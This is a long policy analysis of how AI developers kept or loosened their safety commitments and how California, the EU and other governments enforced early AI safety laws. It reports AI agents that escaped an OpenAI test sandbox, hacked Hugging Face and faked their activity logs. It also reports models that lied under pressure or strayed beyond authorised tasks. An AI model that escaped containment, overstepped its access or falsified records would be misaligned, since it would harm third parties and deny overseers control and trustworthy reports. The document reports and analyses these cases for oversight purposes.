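On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable AI model available, without publishing a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that Google's announcement didn't contain the word "safety". In 2023, Google had promised the White House a report on every major public release that was more powerful than existing models. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly such a model.

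Google said on 2 April that a report was coming. The next day, its head of product for Gemini said the company considered the release "experimental", according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI. The promise covered public releases, and members of the public were already using the model, so this was a reinterpretation.

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was six pages long, and Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an expert on AI governance called it "meager". It did not mention outside testers until Google updated it twelve days later. A longer report followed in June.

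In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that they wanted Google to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, name its outside testers, and count a model as deployed once the public could use it. The last change would have prevented Google from using "experimental" as an excuse. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, but said the institute had received it only after its release. Google also named some of its other testers.

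Google did better with its next major model. In November 2025, it published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and launch coverage by The Stack, a technology site, already linked to a safety report. The criticism may have helped, but by then Google had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to document their safety work, so it might have improved anyway.

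The improvement didn't last. On 12 February 2026, Google released a new version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, Google first said that its tests of the older model applied, then said that it had run additional tests. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, suspects that people had been using this model all along. The delay was shorter than the earlier 22 days, but Google had again released a model first and explained its testing when asked.

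OpenAI had similar problems in 2025. In February, it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published the safety report weeks later. Outsiders had good reason to want this information before the release, even though the delay looks like a low-stakes breach. METR quotes OpenAI's finding that versions of such models without safeguards were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.

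In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This defence was stronger than Google's. Wang and colleagues point out that the original White House promise covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier, and OpenAI already had models that beat GPT-4.1 on many tests. In May, as a concession to its critics, OpenAI opened a web page with safety-test results for its models and promised to update it regularly.

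Meta had published a model card for Llama 4 in April, but researchers complained that it was too short and vague. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if companies couldn't keep even their most basic promises, they were releasing models too quickly. He wanted lawmakers to impose transparency rules that companies couldn't avoid. California passed such a law that September, although its supporters also had other reasons for backing it.

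### xAI and the honesty test

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. It produced a draft on time, but much of the draft consisted of placeholders, and xAI said a finished version would follow within three months. In May, the Midas Project pointed out that this second deadline had passed too. xAI published the full framework in August, six months after the original deadline, so the complaint did not produce a quick result.

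xAI's August framework set an unusually clear limit by ruling out the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replied that losing control of a model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do.

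Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later xAI model, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. The limit may have led xAI's developers to work harder on honesty, or they may have done only enough to pass the test.

xAI missed a harmless deadline and then breached a more important rule, which is the order supporters of early enforcement would expect. But xAI is unlikely to have ignored its honesty limit because nobody had punished it for publishing its framework late. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and the lack of one would explain both breaches. This case therefore fits claim (b) better than claim (a), that tolerated breaches cause larger ones. Anyone who lost confidence in xAI because of the late framework would have been right to expect further trouble.

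### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Publishing a report on time costs a company very little. OpenAI made a much more expensive promise in July 2023, when it created a team to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over four years.

The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people who knew the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Nobody suffered direct harm, since the superintelligent systems the team was preparing for did not exist.

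In July 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Sam Altman, the chief executive, answered that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI had originally promised that percentage for research on controlling superintelligent AI, whereas "safety efforts" could include filtering offensive answers from ChatGPT.

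The amount had also changed. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, the original promise came to 20 units over four years. A fifth of everything it later bought would be worth far more, but only if outsiders could check what OpenAI counted as safety. OpenAI's public answer to the senators therefore made the promise harder to verify.

This is a better test of OpenAI's commitment than anything in the White House study, because keeping the promise would have required a real sacrifice. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments but appears to have broken this one within a year, so its good record on easier promises would have been a poor guide to whether it would keep a harder one.

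### How companies rewrote their frameworks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all changed important wording in their frameworks in 2025:

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on releasing a model | Only if its risk after safeguards is "medium" or below | Only once its risks are "sufficiently minimized" |
| Google DeepMind, on when AI research becomes dangerous | Progress accelerates "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | Progress accelerates "from historical rates" |
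| Google DeepMind, on its argument that a model is safe | The argument "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind, on who decides | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
| xAI, on contacting law enforcement | Notify them "immediately" | "We may notify" them |

Most of these changes gave the companies more discretion. Stelling and colleagues, who compared the versions from Google DeepMind and xAI, acknowledge that some changes may correct badly designed rules, and that a company can simplify its public text while becoming stricter in private. Outsiders can't tell whether either has happened unless the company publishes its reasons. Anthropic did explain its 2026 rewrite at length.

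OpenAI's most controversial change came in April 2025, when its new framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase it. It would also have to announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's.

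Because OpenAI wrote these conditions in advance, the provision is an escape clause, and a fairly careful one. Its main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold. The framework also lets the company's leaders overrule its internal safety advisers, a power the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind began allowing itself to consider how much risk a model would add beyond that already posed by competitors' models. This can be sensible, because withholding a model protects nobody if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also argues that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

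But if every company reasons this way, standards can fall a little at a time. Suppose each new model may be up to 10 percent riskier than the riskiest one already available. Seven releases that each used the full 10 percent would almost double the accepted risk. NASA made the same kind of mistake when it compared new damage to the O-rings with the damage it had already accepted.

Google DeepMind also broadened its framework to cover AI systems that manipulate people, systems that pursue goals of their own, and risks from models used only inside the company. Whether it abandoned its pause commitment is less clear. In the first version, from 2024, Google said it would pause deployment or development, or take additional precautions, if a model approached a danger level before safeguards were ready, so a pause was never the only option. METR still counted the September 2025 version among the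 policies with conditions for halting development. The reviewer who said in 2026 that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments may have been judging the April 2026 version, or may have read the same kind of language more strictly.

Meta was blunter in its framework of February 2025, promising "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta couldn't reduce the danger. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model wouldn't qualify if a rival's offered the same help. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta's newer framework with analysing threats in more detail and covering loss of control over AI, but one reviewer concluded that Meta had retreated from its promise to pause. The institute also criticised Meta for keeping thresholds secret and giving its board no power over releases.

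All four companies had promised at Seoul "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. They have not formally revised that promise, but they can often avoid breaking it because each sets its own thresholds and can decide that a risk is tolerable once its rivals are taking it.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause, but no company had offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the three meant a pause that companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would begin together under terms everyone could verify.

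### Promises that companies kept

Companies have also followed their rules when doing so was inconvenient. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can use a computer to carry out tasks. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but treated it as highly capable in biology as a precaution. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards before releasing a model with that classification, and the company added them. The written rule influenced this decision, much as Anthropic's policy had influenced its handling of Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

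OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing non-public information with the government. Both had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly. An examiner with its own access can discover things that a company would prefer not to publish.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the next month. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

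It is unclear whether a written rule drove this decision. Jain referred to company standards, not to a threshold in the published framework, which suggests the decision rested more on an internal standard and the judgement of the people applying it. The framework may still have played a part. Its 2025 version tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, but not deception. However, it also required safeguards against misaligned behaviour in some highly capable models. OpenAI and its critics had disputed what that requirement meant in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

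The decision is a problem for anyone who wants to predict large decisions from small ones. OpenAI had published reports late and reinterpreted its promise about computing power, yet it gave up the planned release of a major model that had fallen short in alignment tests. Given its earlier record, many observers would have expected it to release the model.

### Did missed small promises lead to weaker large ones?

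At first sight, the five companies with the best-documented records support claim (a):

| Company | Earlier failure on a smaller promise | Later change or breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late and incomplete tests, 2024 | Replaced its general promise to pause, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Late report on Deep Research, February 2025 | Added its clause about rivals, April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Began weighing its risks against competitors', September 2025 |
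| Meta | Thin card for Llama 4, April 2025 | Retreated from its promise to pause by mid-2026, according to one reviewer |
| xAI | Late framework, February to August 2025 | Released a model above its honesty limit, August 2025 |

All five companies in the table fell short on a small promise and later loosened or broke a larger one. The table has no company that kept its small promises, so we can't tell whether such a company would have behaved any better. If each company had an 80 percent chance of loosening a large promise regardless of what it had done before, all five would still do so about a third of the time.

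In some cases, the timing is also too tight for a late report to have led to a weaker framework. OpenAI published its revised framework about two months after releasing Deep Research, and had probably started the revision before anyone could complain that the Deep Research report was late. None of the companies is known to have used a late report as a precedent when it changed its framework. Competition is a simpler explanation for both the late reports and the weaker frameworks, because a company in a hurry will publish its reports late and want fewer rules that could delay its next model.

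Microsoft doesn't clearly provide the missing comparison. It met 73 percent of the White House indicators and published a framework, and neither Stelling and colleagues nor the Future of Life Institute reported that it had retreated from its commitments. But the institute didn't grade Microsoft, and Stelling and colleagues compared old and new wording only for the two companies that updated their frameworks during the research. Microsoft also depended heavily on OpenAI's models, so it may have faced less pressure to weaken its own framework.

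The White House scores also give little support to claim (b). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all among the six highest scorers at the end of 2024, and all four later weakened their pause commitments, if the 2026 index is right. A good score on promises that were mostly easy to keep therefore gave little assurance about harder ones. This doesn't mean that good early behaviour predicts bad later behaviour, because a company that never promised to pause has no such promise to weaken, and the companies with the most detailed promises also build the most capable models.

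Objections had the clearest effect on disclosure. After critics complained, Google added information to its model card and named some of its testers, and OpenAI published more test results. These gains were useful and took little effort. There is much less evidence that objections recovered the computing power for OpenAI's safety team or led any company to restore its promise to pause.

Changes may also have spread between companies. Anthropic added its footnote about rivals in October 2024, OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in September 2025. They may all have been responding to the same competition, and nobody has shown that one copied another. But each clause makes the next one easier to defend, because a company can point to competitors that have already reserved the right to lower their standards.

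## How have governments enforced the first AI safety laws?

In 2025, an AI company that broke a published safety promise could expect little more than criticism. California changed this with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first American law aimed at the developers of the most capable models, and it lets the state sue a company for breaking its own safety policy.

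### A company's own policy becomes a legal duty

The main duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text, which says such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, protection of the model's weights and the risks of using models inside the company, but the company decides what to promise about each.

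It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, no later than the day of release, summarising its risk tests and what it did to follow its framework. A report as late as Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break the law. (The rule exempts models that a developer shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, but that would be a stretch for an "experimental" release open to everybody.)

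Finally, the company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its framework. This ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but the law provides no such defence for breaking the framework itself.

The penalty for each violation is up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Even the smallest company covered by these duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. A company that expects a safety test to delay a major launch by a week could save money by skipping the test and paying the penalty.

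The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers both run a test on 8 March that they last ran on 1 December. If one promised to test every three months and the other promised to test "regularly", the attorney general can sue only the first, because the second has not broken the law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, describes the law's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and don't violate it.

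A company that makes a material change to its policy, such as switching from the first policy to the second, has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can then criticise the change, but nobody has to approve it. A company could also loosen its three-month rule on 27 February, miss the test on 1 March, and arguably wait until 29 March to publish the new rule and the reason for it. A court might decide that the old text remains binding until the company publishes the new one, but the law is unclear on this.

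Vague policies have other causes too. OpenAI had already loosened its wording on acceptable risk five months before Newsom signed the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the company's framework, which meant OpenAI was treating it as capable enough to help someone cause significant harm through hacking.

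Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

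Either part of that defence could fail. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Anthropic's policy at the time instead put the burden of proof on Anthropic.

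OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but it explained it only when it released the model. A company that expects to rely on a disputed reading should settle it beforehand, and SB 53 makes that easy. OpenAI could have corrected the sentence in January and published its reasons. Instead, it clarified the rule in its report on the model that needed the clarification, which would make even an honest correction look much like an excuse.

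The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As far as is known, it has taken no public action over the model since. It may have investigated privately and accepted OpenAI's explanation. It may also have lacked people who could judge the question. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, describes plans by the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Other developers can't tell which explanation is right, so they don't know whether they may interpret their own frameworks the same way.

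### An attack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, the state faced a much more serious incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was a service for downloading software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test.

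About 700 AI agents, or copies of the models working on their own, joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days later. The agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but Hugging Face found no damage to its other public models or services.

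SB 53 requires companies to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow:

| What happens | Does the company have to report it? |
|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody gets hurt | No |
| A model escapes its developer's control and injures somebody | Yes |
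| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring | Only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it |
| An escaped model breaks into another company, and nobody gets hurt | Only if it does more than $1 billion of damage or meets the conditions on deception |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anybody was complying with the law.

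Snow's conclusion is easy to defend for the rules on injury and damage, but more debatable for the rule on deception. KQED says the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI ran, but the text excludes only evaluations designed to produce deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and the agents faked parts of their activity logs. The state would still have had to show that the faked logs revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

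Aviation regulators learn from pilots who nearly hit a mountain, whereas California asks AI companies to report mainly after somebody has died or been injured. This gap makes it harder to enforce rules while breaches are harmless. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The law did not clearly require the company to tell the state then.

Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI and investigators it invited. METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were good enough. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One said they had been the company's contact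 for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or the appropriate people inside the company, but its list of recipients does not include outside evaluators.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stricter security requirements. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

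### California v. OpenAI

Other states reacted before California opened its formal investigation. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in several states wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, complaining that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated environment was isolated. California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

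On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict control.

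According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other laboratories may have identified the problem, but that is an awkward defence, because a danger the whole industry knows about is easier to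 foresee.

If the allegations are accurate, the events resemble the early stages of normalization of deviance, in that the escapes did little harm and the tests continued. The complaint alleges that OpenAI either missed the warning signs or noticed them and carried on, which are different problems. NASA's engineers examined the damaged O-rings and decided they were acceptable, whereas OpenAI may not have been looking for signs of trouble. The court hasn't yet assessed either claim.

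The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that the public shares. SB 53 could still be part of the case, because a business practice can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute. But the state chose to present its most important AI safety case under general laws that it could have used even if SB 53 had never passed.

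One likely reason is that the general laws fit the evidence better. SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its published framework, but the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking internal policies, which may promise more or less than the public document. The general laws also let the state sue directly over misleading assurances and dangerous conduct. If OpenAI had published a very vague framework, it might have faced little risk under SB 53, but it could still have created a public nuisance.

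The penalties are harder to compare because the total depends on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two OpenAI entities for each violation. If a court counted one violation for every loss of control, the penalty for 80 incidents would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. California courts can also count violations by the number of misleading statements or the number of people who received them, which could make the total enormous for a company with so many customers. The state has also asked for OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and for orders to change how the company operates, and the orders probably matter most for safety.

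Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties, so private groups have used another law to seek court orders instead. Four days before the state sued, Public Citizen and three other organisations brought a case under the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents including an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups will have to persuade a judge that all five companies, whose conduct differs a good deal, have unlawful or unfair practices that a court can sensibly correct.

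### Europe's year without fines

The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, from 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, could not fine anybody until a year later. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

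The delay was reasonable because the Commission published the code of practice, which explains how companies can meet the duties, on 10 July 2025, barely three weeks before the duties took effect. The Commission also said that for a year it would treat companies that signed the code as acting in good faith, even if they didn't keep every promise immediately. Most large American developers signed, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

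The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce the model's risks or withdraw the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €600 million. A fine within the first four months would have been surprisingly quick, so it is too early to judge the Commission by the number of fines it has imposed.

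European law also gives companies less reason to make vague promises than SB 53 does, because they must assess and reduce serious risks even if their frameworks don't promise to. Under the code, developers should also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if nobody gets hurt. That rule seems much better suited to an event like the attack on Hugging Face, though it is less clear how far it applies to unreleased models.

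The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. Most duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, because the technical standards weren't ready. Companies can't easily comply without those standards, but when governments repeatedly move a deadline, companies learn that preparing early is a waste of money.

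### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's records could discover a skipped test that outsiders would otherwise never hear about. This would address the main practical weakness of California's SB 53, which relies heavily on what companies publish,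 employees report and watchdogs notice.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had begun an investigation in the summer and sought documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October. The investigation may lead to nothing, but Anthropic has warned that it could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models.

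The FTC has long used the same power against companies that break their own privacy policies. A safety promise can therefore have legal consequences even in a state without an AI law. Like SB 53, this power also gives companies an incentive to promise less, because a company that makes fewer promises has fewer it can be accused of breaking. Around the time the investigation became public, the White House obtained new promises of internal oversight and independent audits from the large developers, but Duball notes that these are nonbinding.

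### Did regulators wait too long?

California took no known public action over an alleged breach that hurt nobody, but sued four months after an attack on another company. In that sense it waited for harm, though the harm was small by the standards of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, while the agents reached five datasets. If the worry is what such agents could do in a few years, the suit came fairly early.

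There is only weak evidence that action over GPT-5.3-Codex in February could have prevented the attack in July. The disputed safeguards were supposed to stop models from going rogue, but the dispute was about safeguards for a release. The attack involved newer models in an internal test for which OpenAI had deliberately removed protections. An inquiry might have made OpenAI more careful in general, but nobody has shown that it would have led anyone to find the flaw in the sandbox.

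Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have helped more. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Wiener told Mission Local that it would have covered the attack. A former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill would have sped up state policy by about two years. Auditors might have found poor monitoring, which they could notice without a technical breakthrough, but they could easily have missed an unknown software flaw.

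In his veto message, quoted in an analysis by the California State Assembly, Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but asked for rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing. His worry was reasonable in 2024, but it is a better argument against detailed technical requirements than against audits and incident reports, which a state would use to gather that evidence. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local after the attack that they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

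Prosecutors have their own reasons to wait, including limited staff and the risk of losing. If Bonta had sued over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge might have ruled that a company can rely on any plausible reading of its own framework, which would have weakened SB 53 in every later case. A suit over a real attack would involve a victim and an investigation, and the judge could see why the rule matters. But companies may treat silence as acceptance, and the state has not publicly objected to OpenAI's reading. Bonta could have avoided both problems by publicly asking OpenAI to correct the sentence, without accusing it of breaking the law.

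Grace periods are easier to defend when a rule is new and companies can't yet know exactly what it requires, as in Europe in August 2025, than when the duty is simple. No developer needs a year to understand a requirement to publish a report on the day of release. A developer could also release several generations of models in that year before anyone could fine it for the first. OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6.2 Astra in about nine months. The EU could have kept its year without fines and still published a list of which companies had met each duty.

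## When should an early rule be changed rather than enforced?

A grace period helps a company that needs time to comply with a sound rule. It won't help if the rule is a mistake, and critics who insist on the rule may do harm. Holden Karnofsky's defence of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the fullest argument that this happened in AI safety. That February 2026 rewrite replaced the general promise to pause with a conditional one.

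Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy, so it is hard to dismiss him as an opponent of safety rules. But he also has a lot at stake. He works for Anthropic and led the rewrite. In his October 2023 post *We're Not Ready*, he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through the marriage.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid rules

Karnofsky reasons that a rigid commitment is useful because it makes the wrong decision harder to take later, but only if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well enough. Otherwise, it can make the right decision harder to take. He now thinks good commitments are harder to write than he had assumed. He would have proposed a far less ambitious first version if he had thought about later changes the way his critics do.

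Flexibility helps only if the people who later decide whether to change a rule judge well under commercial pressure. As the profits from ignoring the rule grow, the case for making it rigid gets stronger, even if the people who wrote it had mediocre foresight.

Karnofsky also objects to requirements that nobody can meet. Readers generally understood the old policy to mean that, above certain thresholds, Anthropic would have to protect its models' weights from hackers working for governments. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build these defences in time, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged the company, so he felt great pressure to conclude that it hadn't.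 He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he feared that the pressure would grow.

This testimony is credible because it is unflattering to his employer. But any threshold creates such pressure if crossing it has burdensome consequences, and the rewrite didn't remove that pressure. Anthropic narrowed its definition of automated AI research twice in the next five months, even though crossing that threshold now had milder consequences. It may have had good reasons both times. Still, letting someone else run the tests would reduce the pressure more directly than making the consequences milder.

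Karnofsky also warns that teams may meet an unreasonable requirement literally but miss its purpose. He doesn't say this happened at Anthropic, but his account of the ASL-3 security standard describes a related problem. The company concentrated on a few measures, especially a limit on how fast data can leave its servers, which makes a file as large as a model slow to copy. Karnofsky considers the limit a reasonable bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

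Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it called for protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't, in which case Anthropic would probably have met the standard without the special measures. This disagreement supports clear rules more than flexible ones, because Anthropic could have settled the question long before the standard applied, instead of eight days before.

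He contrasts this with the work on stopping users from getting weapons advice out of the models, which he considers a partial success because the goal was difficult but achievable. He suggests that a runner will finish a five-kilometre race faster by trying to beat a personal best than by trying to beat the world record. But a company is a poor judge of which goals it can achieve, since it can make almost any goal unachievable by refusing to fund it.

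Finally, Karnofsky argues that a change does less damage if it comes early. He says that if Anthropic had waited until the last possible moment, which he thought might come fairly soon, other developers would have learned that a company can scrap its safety commitments as soon as they become inconvenient. Zvi, who thinks Anthropic broke its word, agrees on this point and thanked the company for admitting the change in advance.

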